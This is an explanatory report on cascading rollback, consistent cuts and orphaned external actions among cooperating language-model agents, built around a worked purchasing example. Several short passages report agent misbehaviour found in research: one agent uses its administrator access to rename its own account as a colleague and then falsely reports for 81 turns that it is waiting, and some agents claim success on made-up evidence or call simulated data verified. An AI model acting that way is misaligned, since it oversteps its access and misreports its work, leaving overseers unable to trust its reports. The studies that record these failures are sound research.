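# Cascading rollback and orphaned actions among cooperating language-model agents

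## Agents, checkpoints and an example of an error found late

In cascading rollback, one program's return to an earlier saved state forces other programs it works with to go back too, and their returns can force still more. A program must go back if it has received a message that the first program sent after saving that state, because in the restored state that message was never sent. The idea comes from distributed computing, the branch of computer science that deals with separate programs cooperating by exchanging messages. In the worst case, called the domino effect, the programs return all the way to the start and lose all their work.

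Groups of AI agents can run into the same problem, but they also order goods, edit shared files and write to customers as they work, and returning an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo any of that. An *orphaned action* is an action that still stands after a rollback has removed the decision behind it. Undoing agents' work is already common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported that agent failures had cost them revenue.

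### What an agent is

In this report, an agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the *harness*. On each turn, the harness gives the model a text, the *context*, which contains the agent's instructions, the messages it has received, the results of its earlier tool calls and its own earlier output. The model writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a *tool call* (a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a search, open a file or send an email), the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and starts the next turn.

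Tool calls are the agent's only channel to anything outside its context, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that work on the same files and servers at once. They distinguish writes, which change something outside, such as a file or a database entry, from reads, which bring a value into the context. That value then stays in the context as a fixed premise. An agent that has read a price of 12 euros will keep using 12 on every later turn, even if the price has changed, until something makes it look again. The same presumably applies to a price it misread.

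When a context gets too long, the harness can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary can keep a wrong figure but leave out the web page that would have shown the error.

### How agents pass work along

In a *pipeline*, each agent finishes its stage and hands the result to the next. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security system in which a triage agent sorts alerts and routes them to specialised investigators, which pass their findings to an agent that decides how to respond. According to the guide, when one alert sets off events across five agents, working out afterwards what happened requires careful logging.

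In a *manager with helpers* arrangement, one agent splits up the job, hands out the pieces and combines the results. This suits code review, where one helper can look for security holes while another checks the tests. Each helper has its own context. It may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the manager receives the conclusion without most of the evidence. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building groups of agents, includes ready-made versions of both the pipeline and the manager arrangement.

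Agents can also work through *shared memory*, a common database or folder where each leaves findings for the others. For the purposes of rollback, this involves messages. Wu and colleagues treat any component whose state changes independently, including a folder of files, as a process, and anything that carries information into a process as a message. A note that one agent leaves in a shared file and another reads an hour later therefore counts as two messages, one into the file and one out of it. The agent that wrote the note may have no record of who read it.

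### Saving, restoring and what lies outside

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that an agent or a whole group can return to. *Rollback* means returning to it and discarding the work done since. According to *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, the classical purpose is to let a long-running computation restart from a saved state after a failure, so that it loses only the work done since that state was saved.

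With agents, it is less obvious what a checkpoint contains. Wu and colleagues sorted 12 agent systems by *recovery boundary*, the part of the system that a rollback restores. LangGraph, a toolkit that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, saves conversation messages, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the files the agent has edited. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents to work in, can save a whole machine, including the memory of its running programs.

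Wu and colleagues also give a formal version, which is easiest to follow in a small case. Take a system of three processes and a checkpoint that covers only the first two. After a rollback at time $t$, work resumes from

$$X = (s_1, s_2, r_3, W_t)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the saved states, $r_3$ is the state of the third process, which the checkpoint does not cover (it may have carried on untouched, or restarted from somewhere else), and $W_t$ is the outside world, which stays exactly as it was at the moment of the rollback. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the pieces fit.

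An agent's conversation can stop matching its files if only one of them is restored. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records a pass. Someone then restores the files to their state before the cleaning but keeps the conversation. The recorded pass was correct when it was recorded, but the project now contains malware again. This can happen in the coding agents Cline and Claude Code because both let users restore files and conversation separately. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind command also doesn't undo changes that shell commands made to files, or most edits by subagents, so rewinding the agent in the manager arrangement usually leaves its helpers' edits in place.

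An *external effect* is a change outside the agents' own restorable state, such as a payment, an order or an email. Elnozahy and colleagues use the standard examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. To *commit* work is to declare it final, so that nobody will roll it back. Before a classical system releases output, it must be able to recover the state behind that output whatever fails afterwards. Researchers call this requirement the output commit problem.

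Once an effect has left the system, the remaining remedy is *compensation*, a new action meant to cancel an earlier one, as a refund cancels a charge. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it in *Sagas* for long database jobs. The job is split into short transactions, and if it breaks off halfway, compensating transactions amend what has already gone through. Compensation differs from restoring an old state. If a shop reserves an item and later abandons the sale, setting the stock count back to its earlier value would wipe out any reservation another customer made in between, as Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*. The shop has to add the item back instead. Compensation also leaves traces. In an example from Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action*, a bank that reverses a mistaken transfer has two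 transfers on its books.

Agents mostly lack these facilities. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing external effects is rarer still. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) adds a requirement that applies only to groups. When several agents write to the same outside state, aborting one must not undo the effects of another. Its open problems include how much to undo at a time, which could be a whole task, a single tool call or a step of reasoning in between.

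### Crashes and silent errors

Most of the classical theory assumes *fail-stop* failures, in which a process loses its working memory and stops. The process sends nothing after the failure, and there is no reason to distrust what it sent before, so the harm is lost work. Elnozahy and colleagues adopt this model in their survey and explicitly leave out other kinds of failure.

A *silent error* is a wrong output that raises no alarm, so the agent carries on and others use what it produced. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard taxonomy of computer failures by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies this as a content failure (the delivered information is wrong) that is unsignaled. However, it uses "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all, which is much closer to a crash.

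The taxonomy also describes how an error spreads from one component to another. The error starts inside component A and may change A's state several times before it affects anything outside A. It spreads when A delivers a wrong result to component B. For B, this result is an external fault, and it introduces an error into B's own state. B can then pass the error on even if it works as its designers intended.

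Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing crashed, and returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's original name.

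An error can occur even when no agent reasons incorrectly. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live server cluster. One was repairing services that ran a faulty program version, and the other was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and made the copy at 6.1 seconds, before the first agent repaired the service at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but a copy of the faulty version remained on the cluster, where it would do no harm until someone sent it traffic.

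A harness can turn even a crash into a silent error. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one manager-and-helpers system, the model provider's content filter had terminated the manager, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### The running example

In this hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses four agents to buy a part and quote a price to a customer. Each agent saves checkpoints independently of the others.

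| Agent | Job | Checkpoints (minute) |
|---|---|---|
| R | researches prices | 0, 5, 15 |
| A | analyses | 0, 10, 20 |
| B | buys | 0, 25 |
| C | writes to customers | 0 |

They exchange six messages. Where a row has two times, the message is sent at the earlier time and arrives at the later one.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 / 3 | m1, A to R: which suppliers stock the part? |
| 7 / 8 | m2, R to A: a list of suppliers |
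| 12 / 13 | m3, A to R: what does the part cost at this one? |
| 17 | R misreads the supplier's price of 21 euros as 12 |
| 18 / 19 | m4, R to A: the price is 12 euros |
| 22 / 23 | m5, A to B: buy 500 at 12 euros |
| 28 | B orders 500 parts from the supplier |
| 30 / 31 | m6, B to C: the parts are on order at 12 euros each |
| 33 | C emails a customer a quote based on that cost |
| 36 | The customer accepts the quote |
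| 40 | A check finds the error |

If R had crashed at minute 17 instead, it would never have sent message m4. A would have kept waiting for an answer, and B and C would have had nothing to act on. The operator could have restarted R from its checkpoint at minute 15, which already includes the question in m3, and R would have looked up the price again. The only loss would have been about two minutes of R's work.

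Instead, twelve euros looks like a plausible price for a part, and A, B and C each use it sensibly. The check finds the error 23 minutes after R made it, a gap called the *detection delay*. By then, the wrong price has been in A's context since minute 19, in B's since minute 23 and in C's since minute 31. The supplier has an order that will cost 10,500 euros, though A's analysis assumed 6,000, and the customer has accepted a quote based on the lower figure.

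Sending all four agents back to minute 0 would clear the wrong price from every context. It would also discard the supplier list and everything else that was correct, and the supplier would still have the order. The remaining questions are which of the agents' states and which of the six messages must be discarded, and what happens to the order and the quote.

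## Orphan messages, consistent cuts and the domino effect

With the checkpoints in the example, the standard rollback procedure sends all four agents back to minute 0, although R's mistake came at minute 17 and everything before it was sound. This happens because of where the agents happened to save their states. Agents whose state is a text that only grows can often avoid this, but showing why requires a few exact definitions, most from the 1970s and 1980s.

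### Which events can have affected which

Clock times don't settle this. Clocks on separate machines disagree, and even with perfect clocks most earlier events have no influence on most later ones. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, therefore defined *happened before* without using clocks. Each process is a sequence of events, and sending a message and receiving one both count as events. The relation $a \to b$ is the smallest one that obeys three rules:

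1. When one process does $a$ and later does $b$, then $a \to b$.
2. When $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a \to b$.
3. When $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then $a \to c$.

"Smallest" means that no event precedes another unless these rules make it so. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other.

R's misreading at minute 17 happened before C's email at minute 33, through m4, m5 and m6. The misreading is concurrent with A's work at minute 15, even though that work came two minutes earlier, because A sent R nothing after minute 12 and so none of the work could have reached R. Lamport interprets $a \to b$ as meaning that $a$ could have affected $b$, not that it did. The misreading would still have happened before C's email in this sense if C had written only about opening hours.

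### Cuts, orphans and lost messages

A *cut* chooses one state for each agent, for example R as it was at minute 15 and A as it was at minute 10. Write $t_i$ for the point where the cut ends agent $i$'s history. The cut is *consistent* if, for every message $m$ from an agent $i$ to an agent $j$,

$$\text{receive}(m) \le t_j \;\Rightarrow\; \text{send}(m) \le t_i$$

In a consistent cut, if the receiver has a message, the sender has sent it. Each comparison uses only one agent's history, so the agents don't need a common clock. Wu and colleagues give an equivalent condition in terms of the happened-before relation: if the cut includes an event, it also includes every event that happened before it.

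An *orphan message* breaks the rule because $\text{receive}(m) \le t_j$ but $\text{send}(m) > t_i$. If the operator restores R to minute 15 and leaves A alone, m4 is an orphan, since A has a price that R hasn't yet looked up.

The opposite case is a message with $\text{send}(m) \le t_i$ but $\text{receive}(m) > t_j$. The cut is still consistent, because the message may still be in transit. If it is never delivered, it becomes a *lost message*. If R had crashed at minute 4 and restarted from minute 0, A would have been waiting for an answer to m1, a question R no longer had. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, a system that guarantees reliable delivery must keep such messages and deliver them again once the receiver has recovered. A system without that guarantee can treat them like any other message the network drops.

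Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) illustrates the problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the first process while it holds the token, and records the channel after the process has sent it, the combined record contains two tokens, although the system has only one. If the observer instead records the channel before the process sends the token, and records the process afterward, the record contains none.

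Chandy and Lamport also proved that a consistent cut doesn't have to match any moment that actually occurred, only a state the system could have passed through between its starting and final states. The proof takes two events that occurred one after the other, the earlier one outside the cut and the later one inside it. They must belong to different processes, and no message can run from the earlier to the later, so swapping them gives another possible run with the same outcome. After enough swaps, all the events inside the cut come first. This result justifies restarting R and A from different minutes.

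### The rollback algorithm

1. Restore the faulty agent to its latest checkpoint before the error.
2. Find every orphan message, counting the agents that haven't moved as being in their present states.
3. Restore the receiver of each orphan to its latest checkpoint before the receipt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no orphans.

The procedure must end, because every round moves some agent to an earlier checkpoint and at minute 0 no agent has received anything. It also goes no further than the checkpoints require, because it moves an agent only when the sender's own forced rollback has undone the sending of a message the agent holds. The operator can therefore deal with the orphans in any order and get the same result. Elnozahy and colleagues call this result the *recovery line*, the most recent consistent set of checkpoints. In practice, each process attaches the number of its current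 checkpoint interval to every message it sends, and the receiver records it. After a failure, one process can collect these records and compute the line in one go.

In the example, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Reason | Agent restored |
|---|---|
| R made the error at minute 17 | R to 15 |
| A received m4 at 19, but R at 15 hasn't sent it | A to 10 |
| R received m3 at 13, but A at 10 hasn't sent it | R to 5 |
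| A received m2 at 8, but R at 5 hasn't sent it | A to 0 |
| R received m1 at 3, but A at 0 hasn't sent it | R to 0 |
| B received m5 at 23, but A at 0 hasn't sent it | B to 0 |
| C received m6 at 31, but B at 0 hasn't sent it | C to 0 |

The cascade starts with m3, a sensible question that A asked five minutes before the error. A has no checkpoint between sending m3 at minute 12 and receiving m4 at minute 19, so it can't undo the wrong answer without also undoing the question. R then has a question that A has no record of asking, and the same thing happens with m2 and m1.

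R's checkpoints at minutes 5 and 15 and A's at minute 10 were all saved after the agent had received a message and before it had replied. That is a natural time to save, but here it makes the checkpoints useless. R's state at minute 15 is inconsistent with A's at minute 10, because m3 would be an orphan, and with A's at minute 20, because m4 would be. Elnozahy and colleagues call the general pattern a *zigzag cycle*, a chain of messages that leaves a process after a checkpoint and returns to the same process before that checkpoint. A message in the chain may be sent before the previous one arrives, as long as both events fall in the same checkpoint interval. A checkpoint on such a cycle can never belong to a consistent set of checkpoints. R's checkpoint at minute 15 would have worked for a crash at minute 17. Two minutes later, whether or not the price was right, it became permanently useless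 because A received m4.

This is the domino effect. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace the idea to the 1975 paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*. That paper was mainly about mistakes left in a program's design, so it is closer to the problem agents face than much of the later work on crashes. It also proposed preventing the effect with *conversations*, in which a group of processes save their states before exchanging messages, exchange messages only with each other, and leave together once each has passed a check on its results.

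The table omits the supplier. If the supplier counted as a fifth process, B's order would be another orphan message, because the supplier received it at minute 28 and B at minute 0 hasn't sent it. Step 3 would require rolling the supplier back to minute 27, but nobody can do that. An order like B's is therefore an orphan message whose receiver can't roll back. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about current agent software, which can save, copy, restore and merge runs, though none of these operations undoes a tool request it has already sent. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school restores a checkpoint from before the school's approval. It may then ask for the same approval again, or go on with one supplier after authorising payment to another.

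### Classical remedies and what they cost

In *coordinated checkpointing*, all processes save together. Treaster notes in *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* that checkpoints can clash when the receiver of a message saves later than the sender. In the simplest scheme, a coordinator tells all processes to stop, clear any messages still in transit, save a provisional checkpoint and report back. Once all have reported, it tells them to make the checkpoint permanent and continue. If the four agents had saved together at minute 15, the rollback would have ended there and they would have kept the supplier list.

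Chandy and Lamport found a way to record a consistent cut without stopping any process. A process records its state, then sends a special message called a *marker* along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its own state does so at once. Because each channel delivers messages in order, a message sent after the sender recorded its state arrives after the marker. The receiver has already recorded its own state by then, so the message can't become an orphan. Messages that arrive on a channel after the receiver records its state but before that channel's marker count as in transit, and the receiver saves them too.

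The main drawback is that output is delayed, because the whole group must take a new checkpoint before any process can release anything to the outside world. B couldn't have placed its order at minute 28 until R, A and C had saved as well. A refined version involves only processes that have communicated, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint.

*Communication-induced checkpointing* lets processes save at any time but forces an extra checkpoint when a message would otherwise create a bad pattern. Under one rule that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a process saves before receiving a message if it has sent anything since its last checkpoint. In the example, this adds three checkpoints: A just before minute 8, R just before minute 13 and A just before minute 19. A can now discard m4 and keep m3. The rollback stops with R at 15, A just before 19, and B and C at 0, where neither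 loses anything it had received earlier. However, a process can't start on the message until it has finished saving, and processes save more often than they need to because none can observe the whole group.

*Message logging* records everything that affected a process from outside, mostly messages and the order in which they arrived. After a crash, the process restarts from a checkpoint, replays the logged messages and returns to its state before the crash. This works only if the process always does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs. A model call can give a different answer the second time, so an agent's log would have to include the model's outputs too. In *pessimistic* logging, a process waits until a message is safely on disk before acting on it. *Optimistic* logging writes to disk later, so a crash can lose the last part of the log and leave other processes depending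 on messages that can't be reproduced. *Causal* logging attaches the unsaved log entries to outgoing messages, so that any process that depends on an event also has the record needed to replay it.

In optimistic logging, if every process that rolls back announces this to the others, one crash can make a process far down the chain roll back repeatedly, and the number of rollbacks can double with each further process. Announcing only the original failure prevents this.

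| Method | Cost while nothing goes wrong | How far a rollback can go | Releasing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints | Some checkpoints are useless | To the start | Not possible |
| Coordinated checkpoints | All save together | Last group checkpoint | Very slow |
| Communication-induced | Extra saves before messages | Possibly several checkpoints | Very slow |
| Pessimistic logging | A wait for each log entry | Last checkpoint | Fastest |
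| Optimistic logging | Little | Possibly several checkpoints | Slow |
| Causal logging | Larger messages | Last checkpoint | Fast |

The last two columns follow the comparison by Elnozahy and colleagues, who also report that every commercial system using message logging had chosen pessimistic logging.

All of these methods were designed for crashes rather than misreadings, and the difference is clearest with logging. A faithful replay of R would reproduce the misreading. A log would be very useful for A, though, because A could replay from its checkpoint at minute 10 to minute 18, after it had asked for the price and before it received the wrong answer.

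### Cascading aborts in databases

Databases have a similar-looking problem. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that the database either completes (commits) or cancels (aborts) as a whole. Suppose one transaction writes a price, a second reads it before the first has committed, and the first then aborts. The second has used a value that was never committed, so it must abort too, and so must any transaction that has read its results. Databases usually prevent this by letting transactions read only committed data, which makes some of them wait.

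These *cascading aborts* spread forward, from a transaction that writes data to the transactions that read it. When the second transaction aborts, the database does not need to cancel a transaction whose committed data the second had read. The domino effect also runs from receivers back to senders, as when A lost the answer m4, then the question m3, and R had to roll back a second time.

A database can also discard too much. It cancels the entire second transaction, including anything that transaction wrote before it read the bad price, so it must also cancel any transaction that read those earlier writes. But this can't become a domino effect if the database guarantees *serialisability*, meaning the outcome is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Each transaction then reads only from earlier ones in that order, so a chain of aborts can't return to where it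 started. Agents that question each other back and forth, as R and A do, have no such order, because each depends on the other's earlier messages.

### When the state is a text that only grows

An ordinary program overwrites its memory as it runs, so its earlier states are lost unless someone saved them. But if the harness only ever adds to an agent's context, the context at minute 40 begins with the complete context from minute 18, and the harness can recover the earlier context by deleting everything added since. What follows is derived from the definitions above, not from experiments.

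Assume that an agent's state consists of its context and that the harness can cut the context before any entry. Call the error $e$, and let $F$ contain $e$ and every event $f$ with $e \to f$. The harness cuts each agent's context just before its first event in $F$ and leaves agents with no such event alone. The result has no orphans. If an agent had kept the receipt of a message whose sending was cut, the sending would be in $F$. By Lamport's second and third rules, the receipt would also be in $F$, so it would have been cut too. No agent can keep more than this, because a consistent cut that includes an event from $F$ must include everything that happened before it, including $e$.

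In the example, this means cutting R before minute 17, A before 19, B before 23 and C before 31. Messages m1, m2 and m3 remain in the histories of both sender and receiver, while m4, m5 and m6 disappear from both. No agent has to roll back twice, so there is no domino effect, but the error's forward spread still makes B and C lose everything they did after the wrong price reached them. R and A benefit most because they keep the supplier list and the question about the price, whereas B and C had received nothing before their cuts.

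Elnozahy and colleagues explain that taking a checkpoint before every receipt that follows a send is enough to prevent the domino effect. An agent's growing context already contains a checkpoint before every receipt. An ordinary program would have to copy its memory for each checkpoint, whereas an agent's harness only has to record where each message begins in the context.

Cutting contexts can still lose messages. Suppose a fifth agent, which had nothing to do with the price, had sent A a correct delivery date at minute 21. A's cut comes before that, so A would lose the date, while the fifth agent's context would still show that it was sent. The harness would have to find the message in the removed part of A's context and deliver it again.

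*Summaries* break the first assumption. Suppose A's context grew too long at minute 20 and the harness replaced it with a summary containing both the supplier list and the price of 12 euros. If the harness discarded the original text, it can no longer cut A before minute 19. Without another saved copy, A must restart from minute 0, which orphans m1 and m3 and sends R back to before minute 3. A single summary can therefore bring back the domino effect. A summary at minute 15 would have done no harm, because the harness could still have cut A at any later point. Keeping the full text outside the context also solves the problem, though the restored context may be so long that the agent soon has to summarise again.

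Files are a problem when the harness doesn't save them along with the context. Suppose A had kept a cost sheet, listing the suppliers at minute 9, rereading the list at minute 11 and entering the price at minute 21, and the only saved copy is the empty one from minute 0. Cutting A's context before minute 19 leaves the price in the sheet. Restoring the empty sheet removes the price, but then A has read a list at minute 11 that the file never contained, so A must go back to before minute 11. That removes m3, so R must go back to before minute 13. The rollback stops there because both contexts can still be cut anywhere, but it has already discarded a good question. A's context also still says that the suppliers are in the sheet, which is now empty, so someone has to redo that write.

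Wu and colleagues measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs with a single agent. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and checked whether the restored parts were consistent. They were inconsistent in 240 runs with Hermes, a general-purpose agent that restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, and in 249 runs with Cline, which has separate restores. The other three systems had no such cases, but two of them, LangGraph and CrewAI (another toolkit for building agents), don't save the files at all. Wu and colleagues count the resulting mismatches separately, and found them in 300 runs with LangGraph and 328 with CrewAI. Only E2B, which saves the whole machine, had neither kind of mismatch.

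One remedy is to save the file before every change. In the example, the cost sheet could then go back to just before minute 21, and A would still have to go back only to minute 19. Hermes does roughly this when the user switches checkpoints on, but it saves each folder at most once per conversation turn, keeps only the last 20 checkpoints per project by default, and skips files over 10 megabytes. Another remedy is to restore the agent's context and its environment together, as *AgentRewind* (2026) does, which is coordinated checkpointing for a group of two.

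Whether the derivation holds for *shared memory* depends on how the memory stores changes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models a group of agents as readers and writers of numbered cells, with a function that returns what a cell contained just before any given time. A real memory could do this if it kept every version of every cell. It would then be append-only, like a context, and the harness could restore it to the moment before the bad write. If new values replace old ones, the harness can restore the memory only to its last saved copy, as with A's cost sheet. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, only 27 have any rollback mechanism.

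The result also depends on whether the whole memory counts as one process or each cell counts as its own. Lamport's first rule orders all the events within a process. If the memory is one process and A writes the wrong price into it at minute 21, that write happened before every later read, including another agent's read of an unrelated note about office closures. The derivation would then cut that agent's context too. If each cell is a separate process, only agents that read the price, or something that came after it in Lamport's order, have to roll back. The harness can find these agents by searching the contexts for the relevant reads, unless a summary has removed those reads.

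## Why late discovery breaks the usual rule of restoring the last checkpoint

After a crash, the usual rule is to restore the latest checkpoint, or the latest consistent set of them. In the example, this rule would fail even without orphan messages. At minute 40, R's latest checkpoint is from minute 15 and is sound. But A's is from minute 20 and contains the price of 12 euros. B's is from minute 25 and contains the instruction to buy 500 parts at that price, but no record of the order B placed at minute 28. If the operator restored B from that checkpoint, B would probably order another 500.

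### The case for the latest checkpoint

For fail-stop failures, a short argument supports the rule:

1. The process stops before it does anything wrong, so its checkpoints are correct.
2. The cause, such as a power cut, isn't part of the saved state, so the process can restart without failing in the same way.
3. Any checkpoint would therefore do, and the latest one loses the least work.

After a silent error, a checkpoint can accurately record a wrong state, as A's and B's latest ones do. The harness can also save the cause of the error. If A's plan had been to accept the first price that came back, restoring A would restore the plan too. Checkpoints from before the error are still free of it, but to use them, the operator has to know when the error happened. That is usually clear after a crash but may not be after a silent error.

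If an agent saves every $T$ minutes and an error is discovered $D$ minutes after it occurs, the agent will have saved about $D/T$ bad checkpoints. With the example's delay of 23 minutes, an agent that saves every ten minutes has two or three bad checkpoints, and one that saves every minute has 23. Frequent saving still helps, because the last good checkpoint is closer to the error, but the harness has to keep enough old checkpoints. If it keeps only the latest $k$, none of them predates the error once $D$ exceeds $kT$.

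### Saving before every output

Saving state before each output solves the output commit problem for crashes, but Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) showed in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* that it can make other failures impossible to recover from. They distinguished *stop failures*, which fit the fail-stop model, from *propagation failures*, in which a bug puts a program into a state it would never otherwise enter. The program may then run for some time and copy bad data to its memory, disk or other processes.

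For stop failures, they proved that recovery is guaranteed only under a rule they call *Save-work*. Before any process shows something to the user, every process must have saved the nondeterministic events that led to it. These are events that can turn out differently when a process repeats them, such as reading a clock or receiving a message. The same applies before a process saves a state that depends on nondeterministic events in other processes. Suppose a program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. If it restarts from before the flip, it may print "tails", and no correct run prints both. Saving the result of the flip before printing it prevents this.

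For an agent, a model call is also a nondeterministic event. R's reading of the price at minute 17 led to B's order at minute 28, so under Save-work R would have had to save its state between those two minutes, including the 12-euro figure. R's latest checkpoint would then have been as bad as A's and B's.

For propagation failures, Lowell and colleagues proved that recovery needs an opposite rule, *Lose-work*, which forbids a process from ever saving on a *dangerous path*. They find these paths by working backwards from the crash, and the position of the bug doesn't matter. A point is on a dangerous path if everything that can happen next leads to the crash. It is also on one if the next event might lead to the crash and would probably have the same result on a second try, as a user's input would. But if the next event could well turn out differently on a second try, such as the order in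 which two messages arrive, and at least one result avoids the crash, the process can safely save just before it.

R's checkpoint at minute 15 is therefore safe if R misread the price by chance. If the layout of the supplier's page makes the model misread the price every time, the dangerous path starts before minute 15, and R will read 12 euros again after being restored.

The two rules conflict when a chance event leads a program into a bug, and the program shows some output before it crashes. Save-work requires a save between the chance event and the output, but Lose-work forbids it. Schemes that save or log every chance event do worst, because they guarantee that the program follows the same path again.

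To find out how often this happens, Lowell and colleagues inserted seven kinds of programming error into the text editor nvi and the database postgres, and collected about 50 crashes for each kind. Both programs saved just before each output or message, which is the least harmful way to obey Save-work in a single-process program. Even so, nvi had saved after the fault took effect in 37% of its crashes, and postgres in 33%. The rate varied from 0% to 92% depending on the kind of error. When the researchers switched the fault off and restarted the programs, the runs that recovered were exactly those with no save after the fault.

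These figures leave out bugs that recur on every run, for which even the program's starting state is on a dangerous path. Earlier studies of three large programs had found that only 5% to 15% of bugs depended on chance. If nvi and postgres are similar, at most 65% of 15% of crashes, or about 10%, satisfy both rules, and the rules conflict in the other 90%. Lowell and colleagues call this extrapolation "somewhat questionable". Faults in the operating system did less damage, with nvi failing to recover from 15% of those crashes and postgres from 3%. Under the best schemes, saving state to recover from stop failures alone slowed programs by only 0% to 12%.

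The theory also assumes that a program detects its own fault and crashes before it outputs anything wrong. In 7% to 9% of the test runs, the program didn't crash and gave incorrect output, and the researchers left those runs out of the crash figures. B's order is the same kind of failure. Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs check their data for errors often, especially just before saving, and crash at once if they find any. An agent could similarly check its figures before each checkpoint, although a check that detects a wrong price is harder to write than one that detects corrupted memory.

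### How long errors stay hidden

The largest set of measurements for agents comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*. They collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels, and two people read the whole run and decided the final labels. The labels mark the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

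The median failed run lasted 27 steps, where a step is one turn of the agent. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Agents had a median of only one step after the error in which they could still have recovered. After the point of no return, no agent was seen to recover by carrying on, but a rollback to before the error might still have worked.

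In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. By then, a harness that saved after every step would have had about 20 checkpoints containing the mistake.

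A visible sign of an error doesn't always reveal its cause. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but mostly repaired the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 26%, it claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually from the point of no return onwards, so an agent's report is a poor way to find errors late in a run.

Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already past the point of no return. It caught 28.8% of the cases that were past it when given the task's requirements, and 18.2% without them. Its alarms were usually right, but the median alarm came no earlier than the point of no return.

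These were single agents, mostly running on models from 2025, so the exact delays may not carry over to newer models or to groups. Misreading a tool's output, which was R's mistake, caused only 4.4% of the decisive errors, while assumptions the agent never checked caused 30.7%. Not every error needs a rollback. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, typically within five steps.

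### Would restoring have been enough?

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. People have marked the agent and step that caused the failure in each run in the collection. A separate instance of Claude read each of the 95 runs in full and filled in a record of 38 fields, including where the error entered, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

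In the median Who&When run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. The wrong result appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. The mean gap was 17.9 steps because a few runs had very long gaps, up to 126 steps.

The agents often had enough information to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted it before the run failed, and in 32 of those the contradiction was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 runs. In 41, it was in some agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

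Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old one. However, the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the agent completely removed the error would probably have succeeded and been excluded. This result therefore isn't evidence that agents never remove an error completely.

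The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, and Wang and colleagues argue that a restore would replay it. In ten of these, a manager had given its team a garbled or different task, and sending the team back to the start would have given it the same brief. The argument is weaker for plans, because an agent that goes back to before it made a bad plan has to make a new one, and nobody reran the agents to see whether it would be better. The remaining four runs had bad data in shared state, which a local restore doesn't reach.

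For each run, the researchers also listed every kind of safeguard that could have both exposed the error and reached the affected state. Checkpoints were listed for only one run, while an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored was listed for 70. A checkpoint can't detect errors, so even in the 35 runs where restoring one would have been enough, something else had to find the error and determine when it happened.

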